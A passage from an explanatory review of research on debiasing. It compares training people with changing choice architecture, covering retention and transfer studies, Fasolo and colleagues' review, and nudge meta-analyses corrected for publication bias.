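The pooled average comes from the same kind of research, so test similarity and selective publication affect it too. It is a better guess than 2.0 for what a new course will achieve, but it does not show what students would gain on a test written by someone else.

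### Twelve studies of lasting effects

An average effect of 0.26 would be of little use if it disappeared within a week. Korteling and colleagues looked for every experiment that tested whether debiasing lasts or carries over to real situations. They required a test at least two weeks after the training, or evidence that people behaved differently in a realistic setting without knowing they were being tested. They did not count correct answers to new questions of a familiar kind, or people's own reports of having learned something, as transfer.

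Their search of four databases and other sources produced 86 articles, of which 34 were duplicates. Of the other 52, 29 did not properly study how to reduce cognitive biases, six tested only near transfer, and five tested neither retention nor transfer. The remaining 12 articles described 17 experiments. All 12 tested retention, but only one, the Paris study with the motor-racing case, tested transfer by these standards.

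Retention was fairly good, with most of the games still having an effect after eight or twelve weeks, the longest delays in these studies. In three of the four studies that tested repeated play, people who played twice did better than those who played once. The benefit of a second session sometimes appeared only at the delayed test. In one study, playing twice reduced bias no more than playing once when people were tested immediately, but it reduced bias more when they were tested twelve weeks later.

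However, 11 of the 12 articles studied games or videos, mostly from the American intelligence programme and on the same six biases. The Hungarian trial was the only one to cover sunk costs, overconfidence and several other errors. Among its students who learned about statistical biases by analogy, 58% said the training had changed a decision, compared with 32% of those who only saw a presentation about them. Korteling and colleagues did not accept this as evidence of transfer, because it depends on what people remember and are willing to claim.

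The reviewers ran a narrow search for the words "debiasing" or "bias mitigation" and deliberately left out studies of better reasoning in a broader sense. This excluded Fong and Nisbett's 1991 experiment, even though it included a delayed test. The reviewers acknowledge that they came across relevant studies that used none of their search terms, and that researchers may have tested other methods, found no effect and never published the results.

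They also misread the one study of transfer. They write that the game's effect carried over in about 19% of the students, which they call low, but 19% is the relative reduction in wrong decisions, not the share of students who applied what they had learned. This does not undermine their main conclusion that there is too little evidence that training substantially improves decisions in real life, because one experiment at one business school would not be enough even if its effect were twice as large.

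### Training people or changing their choices

Korteling and colleagues think many biases come from the way the brain works, so they recommend improving the setting in which people make decisions. A company could require a checklist, or have its staff imagine, before a project starts, that it has failed and list the possible reasons. Ultimately, the researchers expect computer systems that support decisions to help more than training does.

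Fasolo and colleagues are more favourable to training. Their review of 100 experiments found published successes for both training and choice architecture against every category of bias they distinguished. But no experiment compared the two directly, so they could only propose when each might work better.

Choice architecture needs someone who already knows which option is best. An employer can be fairly sure that most staff should save for retirement, so it can enrol them by default. No one can set a sensible default for whether a company should enter a new market, so managers have to reason about it themselves. Fasolo and colleagues therefore recommend training for the early stages of a decision and for unusual or complicated problems. They recommend choice architecture for routine decisions with a known best answer, and for people with little time or attention.

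The choice of method also depends on the organisation. A firm that loses a third of its staff each year also loses a third of the people it has trained, but it keeps a well-designed form. But employees may resent a default if they distrust whoever chose it or want to decide for themselves. These proposals are plausible, but they are mostly inferences from where researchers have used each method, not test results. Irene Scopelliti, one of the three reviewers, also helped run several of the main training trials.

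Some changes to how a choice is presented help people think better without telling them what to choose. In one experiment, recruiters who compared several candidates side by side paid more attention to performance and less to gender than recruiters who judged one candidate at a time. Six of the 100 experiments combined training or warnings with a change in how the choice was presented. One gave doctors a redesigned prescription chart with a checklist, warnings and defaults. Such combinations have had mixed results. In a study of health insurance, adding training to a rearrangement of the options did not have the desired effect.

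Before correction for publication bias, the pooled average effect of choice architecture is higher than that of training. The meta-analysis of nudging that Gigerenzer mentions, by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, found an effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several ways of correcting for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11.

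The effects again differed by type of change. For changes that gave people information or helped them follow through on their intentions, the corrected effect was almost exactly zero. For changes to the structure of the choice, such as defaults, it was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, so these may still work well in some cases. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' optimistic reading and argued that researchers need to find out under what conditions such changes help.

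The gap between 0.26 and 0.04 doesn't show that training works better. Nobody appears to have applied the same correction to the training trials, and it might greatly reduce their average too. The outcomes also differ, since studies of choice architecture often measure what people eat, buy or save, while most training studies measure answers on a test. A default that slightly raises pension saving among 10,000 employees may do more good than a course that moves 30 students up ten percentiles on a test of bias.
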